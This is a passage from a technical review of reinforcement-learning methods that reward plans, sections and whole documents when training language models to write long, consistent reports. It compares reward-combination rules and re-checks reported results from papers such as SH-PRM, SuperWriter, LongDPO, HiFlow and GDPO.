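Gemini 2.5 Flash both supplied the rewards and graded the finished reports. A policy that learns more from Gemini's scores may also fit Gemini's biases more closely, so those biases may not affect all the methods equally, contrary to what Xu and colleagues argue.

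In sample passages about how financial risk spreads between banks, the SH-PRM model put direct and indirect routes under bold headings, while the model trained with a document-level reward described them in a dense paragraph. The researchers treat the headings as evidence of deeper understanding, but both passages make the same distinction, so the main difference is formatting.

As a check on the Qwen3-8B results, a Qwen model also graded the reports. The ranking stayed the same, but the differences shrank. SH-PRM led the document-level reward by 1.19 points instead of 2.19, and its gain over the untrained model fell from 6.12 points to 2.25. The two judges may use the scale differently, but the check suggests some of the improvement was specific to Gemini's grading.

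Human readers also preferred SH-PRM, although by less than the paper's main figures suggest. Three annotators ranked the three models' reports for each of the 100 queries. The published average ranks (lower is better) are 1.84 for SH-PRM, 2.41 for the document-level model and 2.72 for the untrained model. These averages can't all be correct, because they add up to 6.97, while the ranks 1, 2 and 3 add up to 6.

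In the pairwise results in the appendix, annotators preferred SH-PRM to the document-level model in 56% of comparisons and to the untrained model in 60%. They preferred the document-level model to the untrained one in 56%. These percentages imply average ranks of 1.84 for SH-PRM, 2.00 for the document-level model and 2.16 for the untrained model. SH-PRM still comes first, but its lead over the document-level model is modest.

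### Which scores matter, and how many sections

Xu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-32B with one of the three scores removed each time:

| Reward for each section | Overall | Completeness | Insight | Instruction following | Readability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three scores | 38.84 | 36.91 | 33.15 | 45.79 | 41.82 |
| Without relevance | 35.03 | 32.94 | 28.66 | 43.09 | 37.76 |
| Without coherence | 36.04 | 33.78 | 29.86 | 43.77 | 39.29 |
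| Without adherence | 36.36 | 34.42 | 30.13 | 44.11 | 39.14 |
| One overall score | 36.48 | 34.22 | 30.24 | 44.31 | 39.28 |

Removing any of the three scores makes the policy perform worse than training it with a single overall score. Without the relevance score, it falls below the untrained model's 35.85. This is surprising, because if each score made its own contribution, the remaining two should preserve part of the benefit. Perhaps each score stops the policy from exploiting gaps in the other two. Results may also vary by a point or two between training runs, in which case many of the differences in these experiments mean little. The paper gives no error margins to check this.

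Removing the coherence score lowers insight by 3.29 points and readability by 2.53. Removing the adherence score lowers instruction following less than any other quality. These results don't support the researchers' claim that removing coherence mainly harms readability and removing adherence mainly harms instruction following. The three scores seem to improve reports generally, rather than each improving the quality its name suggests.

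Removing the coherence score lowers SH-PRM's score by 2.80 points, to the level of the document-level reward. This is the closest this study comes to showing that it helps to reward a section for fitting the text before it. But nobody counted contradictions in the reports, so the benefit could come entirely from smoother transitions.

Another experiment varied the number of segments per report, using Qwen3-8B:

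| Segments | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 34.26 | 35.64 | 36.95 | 33.20 | 33.58 |

Six segments worked best in this experiment, though it would be unwise to treat six as a general rule. Xu and colleagues explain that a few large segments make the reward too sparse, while many small ones harm the document's coherence. This is plausible, but the score drops by almost four points between six and eight segments, to slightly below the document-level reward, and then rises a little at ten. Six segments also gave the experiment's best WritingBench score, 67.4, but the main SH-PRM model scored 70.6 there with its usual three to six sections.

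### Comparing each section with a reference

*SD-GRPO* compares each section with a correct answer, so it doesn't need a judge's opinion. The researchers tested it on three tasks that differed in how closely the segments were related.

In the first task, a model described three, five or seven photographs placed side by side. A shared reward should do the most harm here because the photographs were unrelated. The reward was BERTScore, which uses a language model to measure how similar two texts are in meaning. Segment-level training beat training on the average of the segment scores in every test. For Qwen3-VL-4B, a model that reads images and text, the advantage was 1.5 points with three photographs, 1.2 with five and 2.8 with seven.

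The second task was to answer four questions about a group of charts. When the models gave short answers straight away, the segment-level reward helped one model and hurt two. When they wrote out reasoning before each answer, it helped all three, by 1.0 to 2.3 percentage points. This agrees with the prediction that a shared reward does more damage to longer segments. The results are averages over three training runs, but the test had only 272 questions, so one percentage point is fewer than three questions.

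The third task is the most like writing a report. The models wrote captions for scientific figures with two to seven parts, and the parts shared context. Here the researchers also tried a blend of the two advantages:

A_blend = α × A_segment + (1 − α) × A_document

with α set to 0.5. GPT-4o compared captions from the three types of training. For the smaller of two models, the blend's share of wins exceeded that of segment-level training by 11.2 percentage points and that of whole-caption training by 10.5. For the larger model, the margins were 17.5 and 8.5. The blend also matched or beat both alternatives on the rewards they were trained to maximize. When parts of a text depend on each other, some of what the interference argument treats as noise is evidently useful.

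In the trial-report example, rollout 2's bad Discussion had a section-level advantage of −1 and a document-level advantage of +0.33. An equal blend gives −0.33, so training still discourages it, but less strongly. The blend doesn't help with the two openings, where the section-level and document-level advantages are exactly opposite. Both would get 0, and the policy wouldn't learn which one leads to the better report.

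Most reports have no reference text for each section, and even when one exists, a good Discussion can differ from it in almost every sentence. References can still discourage contradictions indirectly. If the reference Methods and Results both give 412 participants, generated sections that match them closely will also agree with each other. This works only if the score is sensitive to a single wrong digit, and a general similarity measure such as BERTScore may barely change.

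### Finding the boundaries automatically

Many texts have no headings to divide them into sections. *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (Yin, Yang et al., 2025) finds boundaries using the predictability of each token. It measures this with the entropy of the probabilities that a language model assigns to every possible next token. Entropy is low when one token is nearly certain and high when many are plausible. The next token is usually easy to predict in the middle of a set phrase and harder to predict at the start of a new idea, so a new segment begins wherever the entropy exceeds a cutoff of 1.75. The resulting segments are at most about 20 tokens long.

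Their reward model scores each segment and averages the scores for the whole response. It learns from ordinary preference pairs, by adjusting its scores until the preferred response has the higher average, so nobody has to label individual segments. The researchers trained Phi-3-mini, a model with 3.8 billion parameters, using rewards for units of four different sizes. These are its win rates on two chat benchmarks, with the AlpacaEval figures corrected for response length:

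| Unit that receives a reward | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Whole response | 27.05% | 31.3% |
| Sentence | 25.56% | 32.8% |
| Entropy-based segment | 31.05% | 34.0% |
| Single token | 27.82% | 27.2% |

Entropy-based segments produced the best results on both benchmarks, and also beat whole responses and tokens with two other models. Smaller units were therefore not always better. A single token can be just part of a word, so its contribution is hard to judge.

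A reward model has to suit the unit of text it scores. When Yin and colleagues trained Phi-3-mini using segment scores from a reward model that had been trained on whole responses, its AlpacaEval win rate fell from 18.89% to 14.39%. Scoring single sections of a report with a whole-document reward model risks the same problem.

Typical scores also changed with a segment's position in the response, so the researchers estimated the mean and spread at each position and adjusted the rewards accordingly. Without any adjustment, the AlpacaEval win rate was 19.64% instead of 31.05%. SH-PRM avoids this problem because it compares only candidates for the same section, such as two Summaries.

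Scoring individual sentences worked better in *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2025). The model defines a sentence's reward as how much adding it changes the score of the text. With equal weights, these rewards add up to the score of the whole response, so the researchers trained the model to weight sentences differently. On RewardBench, which tests how well reward models pick the better of two responses, the equal-weight version was right 78.00% of the time, the same as an ordinary response-level model. Learned weights raised this to 80.72%, mainly through better results on reasoning tasks.

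The gains in the trained policy were less clear. A model trained with sentence rewards won 58.5% of comparisons against one trained with response-level rewards, but only 51.4% after correction for length.

Differences in segmentation may explain why sentences did better here. Yin and colleagues split the text at commas and colons as well as full stops, whereas Qiu and colleagues used a neural network trained to find sentence boundaries. Poor boundaries can evidently cancel out the benefit of finer rewards, because when Qiu and colleagues used a smaller, less accurate network, the resulting policy won only 39% of comparisons with the original.

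Both studies used chat responses, and neither tested documents with sections. Segments of 20 tokens are also too short to contain a whole argument. For reports, the outline is probably a better guide to where each reward should start and end.

### Scoring neighboring sections together

Scoring each section in isolation misses problems that appear only when two sections are read together. *Towards Hierarchical Multi-Step Reward Models for Enhanced Reasoning in Large Language Models* addresses a similar problem in mathematics. A step in a solution may contain an error that the next step corrects, but a scorer that learns only from single steps treats the error as final.

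The Hierarchical Reward Model learns from both single steps and pairs of neighboring steps. A solution with N steps provides N single steps and N − 1 pairs. Suppose one step contains the error 7 × 8 = 54 and the next corrects it to 56. The scorer learns from the first step alone that the calculation is wrong, and from the pair that the solution then corrected the error. After training, the scorer grades only single steps.

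The researchers tested it by having Qwen2.5-72B-Math-Instruct write several candidates for each step and keeping the one with the highest score. They compared it with a standard step-by-step scorer, and with an outcome scorer that chose among complete solutions:

| Number of candidates | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome scorer | 62.2% | 67.7% | 65.5% | 65.5% | 63.3% |
| Single steps | 70.0% | 64.4% | 61.1% | 58.8% | 57.7% |
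| Single steps and pairs | 72.2% | 71.1% | 74.4% | 80.0% | 80.0% |

With single-step training, accuracy fell as the number of candidates rose, probably because a larger set is more likely to include a wrong step that the scorer rates highly. Training on pairs prevented the decline.

The advantage was smaller when the labels came from an automatic method instead of human annotators. With 512 candidates, Qwen2.5-72B-Math solved 72.2% of the problems using the hierarchical scorer and 70.0% using the single-step scorer. All the reported accuracies are multiples of 1/90, which suggests that the test had only 90 problems and that the 2.2-point difference would be two problems. The researchers lacked the computing power to use the scorer for reinforcement learning, so its value as a training reward is unknown.

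A scorer that received neighboring sections together could compare the 412 participants in Methods with the 421 in Results. It would miss the same mismatch between the Summary and Results, because Methods lies between them. Only four of the ten pairs of sections in a five-section report are neighbors, and only nine of the 45 pairs in a ten-section report. The other pairs matter because reports tend to repeat their main figures in the Summary, the Results and the Conclusion.

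Giving the scorer all the earlier text, as SH-PRM does, covers every pair of sections, because one always comes after the other. However, the input is longer, so a conflicting number is easier to overlook. The judge would also need instructions to look for conflicts, which SH-PRM's judge did not have.

In a math solution, a wrong step does little harm if the next one corrects it, because only the final answer counts. But a report that gives the wrong number of participants in Methods and the right one in Results is still faulty, because some readers will see only the wrong number. A scorer for neighboring sections would therefore have to treat the later number as a conflict, unless the text says it is a correction.

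## Training the outline and the sections together

SH-PRM gave the policy a finished outline and trained it only to fill in the sections. If an outline put the same material under two headings, training on section scores couldn't fix it. Other methods also train the policy to plan, so the levels of their hierarchy are stages of writing: a plan, then a draft, and sometimes a revision. Plans are hard to score because their quality depends on the text they lead to, which hasn't been written yet.

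### Summaries of summaries

An early experiment with hierarchical feedback worked in the opposite direction, from the parts to the whole. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, trained GPT-3 models that could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time to summarize entire novels. A program cut each book into chunks, and the model summarized each chunk. The model then summarized those summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and repeated this until a single summary covered the book.

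At each level, people compared pairs of summaries, and a reward model was trained on their choices. Reinforcement learning then trained one policy for all levels. People judging a higher-level summary could rely on the summaries below it instead of reading the book. If they had needed to read the book, each training example would have cost more than 50 times as much.

The summaries matched the quality of human-written ones for about 5% of books. Most included important events, but they often left out important details or missed the broader context. Above the lowest level, the model worked only from summaries, so it couldn't recover anything an earlier summary had left out. A version trained only on human examples wrote one summary of Barack Obama's memoir that moves from his expectation that politics will be brutal to a woman called Laura with breast cancer, and then to policy in the Middle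 East. The anecdote apparently reached the top level without the context that explained it.

Whenever training changed the policy, its lower-level summaries also changed, so the higher levels received inputs unlike those they had trained on. The mismatch was worse at higher levels and later in the book. Wu and colleagues therefore trained the lowest level first. They found that more training there generally led to better-rated summaries one level up, although they didn't measure this systematically.

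However, rewards never passed between levels. If a chapter summary left out a detail that the book summary needed, the weaker book summary didn't lower the chapter summary's reward.

### Passing the final score back

*SuperWriter* (Wu, Bai and colleagues, 2025), from the team behind LongWriter-Zero, passes the final score back to earlier stages. GPT-4o first planned, drafted and revised texts for 4,000 user instructions. Two agents discussed an outline with a word count for each paragraph. A writer then organized its ideas for each paragraph before writing it, and a checker looked for problems such as logical inconsistencies, which an editor fixed. This took 30 to 40 model calls per text. The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-7B on the results to do the same work in three steps.

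They then used *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which trains the policy on pairs of texts without a separate reward model. For a preferred text y⁺ and a rejected text y⁻, DPO minimizes

loss = −log σ(β × [Δ(y⁺) − Δ(y⁻)])

where Δ(y) is how much training has raised the log-probability of y compared with the starting model, and β is a constant. This is the same formula that trained LongWriter-Zero's writing reward, with β × Δ in place of the reward model's score. The pairs can all be prepared in advance, which avoids the cost of generating and scoring long texts during training. But a pair records only which text is better, so a narrow win counts as much as a clear one.

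To create the pairs, the policy writes five plans for an instruction, four drafts from each plan and three revisions of each draft. The paper calls this Monte Carlo tree search, a method that usually spends more effort on promising branches, but here every branch gets the same number of continuations. The result is 60 finished texts. The model QwQ-32B scores each text three times on six qualities that suit the instruction, and the average determines its rank:

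| Rank among the 60 texts | Points |
|---|---|
| 1–10 | +2 |
| 11–20 | +1 |
| 21–40 | 0 |
| 41–50 | −1 |
| 51–60 | −2 |

A draft's value is the average of its three revisions' points, and a plan's value is the average of its four drafts' values. For example, if a draft's revisions rank 4th, 15th and 31st, they get 2, 1 and 0 points, so the draft's value is 1. If the other three drafts from the same plan have values of 0.67, 0.33 and 0, the plan's value is 0.5.

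The researchers then select six pairs. They pair the best plan with each of the two worst plans. For each of the two best plans, they pair the best draft with the worst. For each of those two best drafts, they pair the best revision with the worst.

If the two openings in the earlier example were plans in SuperWriter, this procedure would correctly rank the one that led to the better report higher, because it scores a plan only by the texts that follow from it. Averaging also favors plans that the policy can carry out reliably. A plan that leads to one excellent report and eleven poor ones scores lower than a plan that leads to twelve decent ones, which is sensible if the finished model will write only one report per request.

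The drawbacks are that 60 long texts yield only six pairs and that a low score comes with no explanation. If a draft of the trial report changes 412 participants to 421 and the revisions keep the mistake, the plan loses points even if it never mentioned the number. Averaging over twelve texts reduces the effect of such errors but doesn't eliminate it.

These are the WritingBench scores after each step of the training:

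| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | WritingBench |
|---|---|
| Original model | 7.43 |
| Fine-tuning on finished texts only | 8.21 |
| Fine-tuning on plans, drafts and revisions | 8.47 |
| Preference pairs from all three stages added | 8.51 |

Nearly all of the improvement came from imitating GPT-4o's texts and the way it produced them. Preference training added only 0.04 of the 1.08 points, which is weak support for the researchers' claim that the ablation shows this training is effective. They also didn't compare it with ordinary DPO on finished texts, so it is unclear whether passing the score back helped.

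SuperWriter's three stages don't guarantee a more coherent text either. *A Multi-Framework Comparison of Outline Stages in Long-Form Generation with LLMs* (2026) compared seven writing frameworks. In one test setting, SuperWriter scored highest on HANNA, a measure of story quality, but scored 0.23 points below a baseline with no planning on another measure, WriteJudge. The baseline also ranked first for clarity and coherence. The 0.23-point gap is smaller than the standard deviation of SuperWriter's scores (0.63), so it doesn't show that planning does harm.

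### A memory of earlier facts

*LongDPO* (Ping, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) looks for contradictions while the policy is still writing, whereas a score for the finished text can only penalize them afterward. The policy writes four candidates for the next passage, each up to 2,048 tokens long. The search picks one and continues from it, for up to four passages. As in SH-PRM, the candidates share the same earlier text, but in LongDPO the policy writes that text, while SH-PRM takes it from a finished report.

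Llama-3.1-70B acts as the judge and rates each candidate from 1 to 5 on seven principles. The search then considers the candidates in order of

v + α × √(2 × ln(N / (1 + n)))

where v is the candidate's average reward, n is how often the search has visited it, N is how often it has visited the passage before it, and α is a constant. The second term favors candidates that the search has explored less. When the search reaches the end of a text, it also updates the values of earlier passages, so a passage can gain or lose from what follows it.

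Before choosing a candidate, the search checks it against a memory of facts from the passages already chosen. The judge extracts these facts and discards any that conflict with its own knowledge. A program splits the candidate into 128-word chunks and uses a language model to measure how similar each chunk is in meaning to each stored fact. If the similarity is at least 0.8, the judge compares the chunk with the fact. If the judge finds an inconsistency, the search moves on to the next candidate.

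In the trial report, the memory might contain "The trial enrolled 412 participants" from the Methods section. If a candidate Results section gives the number as 421, the similarity measure should match the relevant chunk with the stored fact, so the judge only has to compare a sentence with a short passage.

The check can miss a contradiction between a sentence and a 128-word chunk that also covers other subjects, because the two may not be similar enough for the judge to compare them. Discarding facts that conflict with the judge's knowledge makes sense for a report, but in a novel it could remove facts about the invented world, which the text has to keep consistent. The check also treats the earlier statement as correct, so if Methods wrongly gives 421, the search will reject a Results section with the right number.

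The memory check also doesn't consistently train the policy to avoid contradictions, although it keeps detected ones out of the preferred passages. In each pair, the preferred passage is the highest-ranked candidate without an inconsistency, but the rejected passage is a random choice from the other three. If only one of the four candidates contradicts the memory, it has a one-in-three chance of becoming the rejected passage.

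If even the best candidate has an average rating of 2.5 or lower, the judge compares it with candidates that did better on particular principles and writes critiques. Each critique includes an analysis, a confidence score and a suggestion for improvement. The policy then rewrites the passage using up to three of the suggestions, and the new version becomes the preferred one. DPO trains on each pair with the earlier text as part of the prompt.

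Ping and colleagues trained two models that had already been fine-tuned to write long texts. For comparison, they trained the same models with ordinary DPO, using the highest-scoring of four complete texts as the preferred one. GPT-4o judged the quality of the results on LongBench-Write, which also has a separate score for keeping to the requested length:

| Model | Training | Average quality | Quality, 4,000–20,000 words | Length score, 4,000–20,000 words |
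|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongWriter-Llama | No further training | 85.10 | 79.20 | 80.80 |
| | Ordinary DPO | 85.66 | 80.90 | 81.07 |
| | LongDPO | 88.28 | 85.06 | 88.25 |
| LongWriter-Qwen | No further training | 85.08 | 78.13 | 58.69 |
| | Ordinary DPO | 85.07 | 78.82 | 60.89 |
| | LongDPO | 88.54 | 85.41 | 71.14 |

LongDPO beat ordinary DPO by about three points on average and by more for the longest texts. The critiques seem to account for most of this gain. Without them, average quality was 86.27 for the Llama model and 85.12 for the Qwen model. The Qwen score is almost exactly what that model had before training. When the models wrote their own critiques, the scores were 86.96 and 87.20. Much of LongDPO's advantage may come from a much larger model's critiques, whereas ordinary DPO used that model only to rank texts.

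Training passage by passage also helped a little. With the same training data, stepwise DPO scored 1 to 2 points higher than ordinary DPO on LongGenBench, which tests whether long texts follow detailed instructions.

To test the memory, the researchers measured how well the Qwen model could check claims against source documents. It scored 72.92 before training, 72.30 after training without the memory, and 73.67 after training with it. This improvement in fact-checking doesn't show whether the model's own long texts contained fewer contradictions.

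Human annotators comparing the texts for consistency preferred LongDPO's in 61.7% of comparisons and the original model's in 21.6%, with the rest tied. All the published percentages are close to multiples of 1/60, which suggests about 60 comparisons. The large difference is encouraging, but it reflects the entire method. Annotators did not compare LongDPO's text with text from ordinary DPO or from LongDPO without its memory.

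### Scoring the plan and the text

LongDPO works without an outline, and SuperWriter scores a plan only after the texts are finished. *HiFlow* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines feedback on the plan with feedback on each segment of text.

The tasks include a diary with 52 weekly entries, a year of menus and a floor-by-floor design for a skyscraper. Each task has requirements that apply once, over a range of entries or at regular intervals. For example, a diary might have to include a martial arts camp in a particular week and regular visits to a jazz club.

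The policy first writes several plans. If an entry in a plan breaks a requirement, the policy revises only that entry. A language model then accepts or rejects each plan on six criteria, including completeness and consistency with the prompt. The paper describes this filter as a product of six scores, so one serious failure can get a plan rejected. A plan that scored 0.9 on every criterion would get only 0.53 overall.

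The next stage scores the individual entries of the accepted plans. For each entry, the policy generates several possible continuations, and the entry's reward is their average:

r(z) = [R(z + continuation 1) + … + R(z + continuation N)] / N

where z is the entry and R is the score for the entry together with a continuation. At the planning level, R measures structure and how well the requirements are met. The same formula gives the reward for a segment of text, with R also covering the quality of the writing. DPO then trains the policy on pairs of better and worse plan entries, and on pairs of better and worse segments.

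The two levels influence each other because the plan determines what each segment should contain, and the continuations give an early indication of the text a plan will produce. However, the text influences the plan less than in SuperWriter, because HiFlow scores plan entries without generating the full text. The paper also describes the training inconsistently, since the main text describes DPO but the algorithm in the appendix uses advantages and clipping, as in GRPO.

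HiFlow raised the share of requirements that Qwen2.5-7B met from 36.06% to 57.38%. CogWriter, which plans and writes in stages without this training, reached 42.20%. Text quality, as rated by a language model, rose only from 78.00 to 78.58. On the smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, HiFlow may not have done better than CogWriter. The paper reports a higher average accuracy for HiFlow (22.11%, against 20.78% for CogWriter), but averaging its results for the three types of requirement gives 20.78% for HiFlow and 21.27% for CogWriter.

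A second experiment with Qwen2.5-7B tested the planning and generation parts separately. "Memory" is a rating of how consistent people, events and facts remain over the text, and is one of the four ratings in the quality average:

| Parts of HiFlow used | Requirements met | Text quality | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 40.05% | 37.01 | 36.45 |
| Planning | 59.59% | 41.10 | 38.20 |
| Generation | 46.32% | 47.16 | 46.15 |
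| Both | 65.58% | 50.90 | 48.95 |

Planning improved the share of requirements met by almost 20 percentage points but the memory rating by less than two points. Generation improved the memory rating much more than the share of requirements met. Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. Zhu and colleagues write that planning alone is worse than generation at meeting requirements, but their own numbers contradict this.

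These results need independent confirmation. The paper doesn't explain why the original Qwen model scores 78.00 for text quality in the main results but 37.01 here. It also says that the same 400 synthetic tasks were used for training and evaluation, yet claims that the model wasn't trained on any test tasks. If the tasks did overlap, the gains may come partly from training on the test tasks.

### What a plan can settle in advance

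Scoring a plan is useful mainly because it can remove a conflict before the policy writes it into several sections. Suppose the plan for the trial report gives the number of participants as 412 under Methods and 421 under the Conclusion. HiFlow's plans average 250 to 300 words, so the two numbers would be close together, and correcting one line would give both sections the same figure. In the finished report, the scorer would have to find the numbers thousands of words apart, and a correction might also affect percentages and arguments based on the wrong one. Plans also take little compute to generate, so the policy can try many of them.

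An outline can prevent conflicts between sections only over details that it contains. A typical outline might say "Methods: recruitment and outcome measures" and leave the number of participants for the draft. A more detailed outline would prevent more conflicts, but one that fixed every number, date and definition would begin to resemble the report itself and be almost as hard to check.

The draft can also depart from a sound plan or add conflicts of its own. In a sample diary from a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with HiFlow, the entry for September 15–21 has the narrator's family celebrating the New Year. Many of the facts that a diary must keep consistent first appear in the entries, which may explain why planning had only a small effect on HiFlow's memory rating. LongDPO's memory covers such facts because it draws them from the text itself, and other methods track the state of a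 story in a similar way. A revision stage can also correct conflicts in the draft. *R2-Write* (2026), which trains models to reflect on their drafts and revise them, found that rewarding this process further improved performance on several writing tasks.

None of these studies isolates the effect of rewarding the plan. Some show only that having a plan helps. In *EIPE-text* (2023), for instance, stories written with a plan won 76.7% of comparisons against stories written without one and lost 20.9%. LongWriter-Zero also improved with a planning step, but none of its rewards measured the quality of the plan. HiFlow comes closest, but its planning results combine the effects of writing a plan, repairing it, filtering out bad plans and training on plan rewards.

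SuperWriter's data would allow a more direct test. Two of the six preference pairs for each instruction compare plans, so researchers could train one model on all six and another on only the four pairs of drafts and revisions. Both models would still plan before writing. Comparing how many contradictions their finished texts contain would show whether rewarding better plans makes sections more consistent.

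## Combining rewards, and how one crowds out the rest

A scheme that scores plans, sections and whole documents produces several numbers for each rollout, and the training program has to combine them into one update, usually by adding them up. A high score on one component can then make up for a low score on another, so a report that contradicts itself can still outscore a consistent one if it is better written.

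### Five rules and two drafts

Suppose scorers rate two drafts of the trial report from 0 to 1 on section quality (q), global coherence (g) and consistency (c). Draft A reads well but contradicts itself, so it gets 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2. Draft B is mediocre throughout and gets 0.6 for all three.

| Rule | Formula | Draft A | Draft B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | q + g + c | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| Product | q × g × c | 0.144 | 0.216 |
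| Minimum | the lowest of q, g and c | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Gate | c, plus q + g if c is at least 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| Constraint | q + g, provided that c is at least 0.5 | ruled out | 1.2 |

Only the sum ranks draft A first. A's lead is small, but if GRPO compared just these two drafts, it would still give A an advantage of +1 and B an advantage of −1.

A *weighted sum* multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results. Draft A is 0.5 ahead on quality and coherence together and 0.4 behind on consistency, so draft B wins once consistency has more than 1.25 times the weight of the others. But that weight suits only this pair. If A contained a single wrong number and got 0.55 for consistency, the weight would have to exceed 10 for B to win, and random variation in the consistency score would then outweigh everything else.

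In a product, the gain from improving one score depends on the others. Raising draft A's consistency by 0.1 adds 0.072 to the product, while raising its section quality by 0.1 adds only 0.016. The policy therefore gains most by raising its lowest score. Multiplying works only if scores can't be negative, because two negative scores would give a positive product. Many reward models produce negative scores.

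Taking the minimum goes further, since only an improvement in the lowest score raises it. It also requires the scores to be on comparable scales. If the coherence scorer rarely gives more than 0.5, coherence will nearly always be the minimum, and the policy will learn little about anything else.

A *gate* pays one component only if another has passed, so draft A gets nothing for its good writing. A *constraint* also sets a threshold, but in training it usually applies to the average over many drafts. The aim is to maximize the average of q + g while keeping the average of c at or above a threshold t. The standard method uses a weighted sum whose weight λ changes during training:

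reward = q + g + λ × (c − t)

λ ← max(0, λ + η × (t − average c))

where η sets the size of the adjustment. If t is 0.5 and the latest drafts average 0.4 for consistency, λ rises. Once the average passes 0.5, λ falls, possibly to zero, and the policy can concentrate on quality and coherence. Nobody has to guess a weight such as 1.25 in advance. However, a policy could meet this threshold by making half its reports perfectly consistent and the other half hopelessly contradictory, whereas a gate judges each report separately.

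### The component that varies most

Even with equal weights, the components of a sum don't have equal influence. For a sum of several rewards, the GRPO advantage works out as

A = (σ₁ / σ) × A₁ + (σ₂ / σ) × A₂ + …

where A₁ is the advantage the rollout would get from the first component alone, σ₁ is that component's standard deviation within the group, and σ is the standard deviation of the total. A component's influence therefore depends on how much it varies between rollouts for the same prompt. A score out of 100 has no influence at all if every rollout gets 90.

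In the trial-report example, the judge gave the four rollouts 8, 7, 7 and 4 out of 10. Suppose a separate check gives 1 point to a consistent report and 0 to a contradictory one. Rollout 1, with its 412 participants in one section and 421 in others, gets 0:

| Rollout | Quality | Consistency | Sum | Advantage from the sum | Advantage with separate normalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0 | 8 | +0.58 | −0.37 |
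| 2 | 7 | 1 | 8 | +0.58 | +0.46 |
| 3 | 7 | 1 | 8 | +0.58 | +0.46 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 5 | −1.73 | −0.54 |

Summing the rewards gives the contradictory report the same advantage as the consistent rollouts 2 and 3, because one extra point for writing quality offsets the contradiction. The standard deviation is 1.5 for quality and 0.43 for consistency, so quality has about 3.5 times the influence.

LongWriter-Zero's remedy, shown in the last column, is to convert each reward into an advantage and then average the advantages. This gives each component the same influence, and training discourages the contradictory report.

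However, this also magnifies trivial differences within each component. If the consistency scores were 0.91, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.90, rollout 1 would get a consistency advantage of +1.73, as large as the penalty it got for a real contradiction. Rare failures also get large penalties. If one rollout in a group of 16 fails the check, it gets an advantage of −3.87 and the others get +0.26 each. A penalty that large is useful if the contradiction is real, but harmful if it is a false positive.

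### Testing normalization against the sum

LongWriter-Zero's developers didn't compare their method with a plain sum, but *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports that comparison for a very similar method, Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization. This method normalizes each reward within the group, adds up the results, and then normalizes the totals across all the prompts in the training batch. The last step keeps updates from growing as developers add more rewards, and training sometimes failed without it.

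The argument for GDPO is that normalizing a sum of rewards loses information. Suppose two rollouts are scored on two pass-or-fail tests, and one rollout fails both. GRPO gives the same pair of advantages whether the other rollout passes one test or both. GDPO gives advantages twice as large when it passes both as when it passes one.

Another of the paper's examples doesn't work. Three rollouts score 1, 1 and 0 on one reward and 0, 0 and 1 on the other, so every total is 1 and GRPO gives each rollout an advantage of zero. Liu and colleagues claim that GDPO would give non-zero advantages, but the two sets of normalized scores are exact opposites, so with equal weights they cancel out.

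In the first experiment, Qwen2.5-1.5B learned to call external tools. One reward, from −3 to 3, measured whether it made the right calls, and another, 0 or 1, checked the format of its output. These are averages over five training runs:

| Training | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.88% | 4.74% |
| GRPO on the sum | 30.18% | 76.33% |
| GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | 29.26% | 0% |
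| GDPO | 32.81% | 80.66% |

GDPO scored highest on both accuracy and format. It also led with a 3-billion-parameter model, but by only 1.7 points in accuracy and 0.6 points in format.

The third row is an extreme case of crowding out, since the policy learned correctness and nothing of the format. Correctness could vary by 6 points and format by only 1, but this difference in scale alone doesn't explain the result. Ordinary GRPO has the same imbalance, because it divides the whole sum by one number, and it did learn the format. Liu and colleagues suggest that leaving out the division makes training unstable.

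Other researchers have since adopted GDPO. *APE* (2026) uses it to train a model that improves prompts for image generators, and *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) uses it for answering questions with a search engine. Neither these tasks nor the experiments in the original paper involve writing long documents.

### When one reward is easier to earn

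Separate normalization gives reward components equal influence on an update, but some are still much easier to improve than others. Liu and colleagues trained three models to solve math problems, with one reward for a correct answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens. With the smallest model, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, both GRPO and GDPO reached nearly the maximum length reward within about 100 steps, while the correctness reward fell. The correctness reward recovered under GDPO, but began to decline again under GRPO after about 400 steps.

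Across the three models and five benchmarks, GDPO always produced fewer overlong answers than GRPO. It was more accurate in 10 of the 15 comparisons, less accurate in four and tied in one, so the paper's claim that it consistently outperforms GRPO is true for length but not for accuracy.

Reducing the weight on length had surprisingly little effect. With DeepSeek-R1-7B, cutting it from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers on AIME, a set of competition problems, by no more than 1.3 percentage points. The share clearly rose for both methods only when the weight was cut to 0.25.

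A gate worked better. The policy now earned the length reward only if its answer was also correct. These are the AIME results for DeepSeek-R1-7B:

| Training | Correct answers | Answers over 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, no gate | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO, no gate | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, with gate | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, with gate | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Without the gate, a short wrong answer and a long correct one both earn 1 point, so the policy can learn whichever is easier. With the gate, a wrong answer earns 0, a long correct answer 1 and a short correct answer 2. The gated reward ranks correctness above brevity for any positive weights.

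GDPO with the gate was the only version more accurate than the untrained model on AIME, although it produced more long answers. On the other four benchmarks, adding the gate changed GDPO's accuracy by between −0.4 and +1.9 points, so the large gain on AIME isn't typical.

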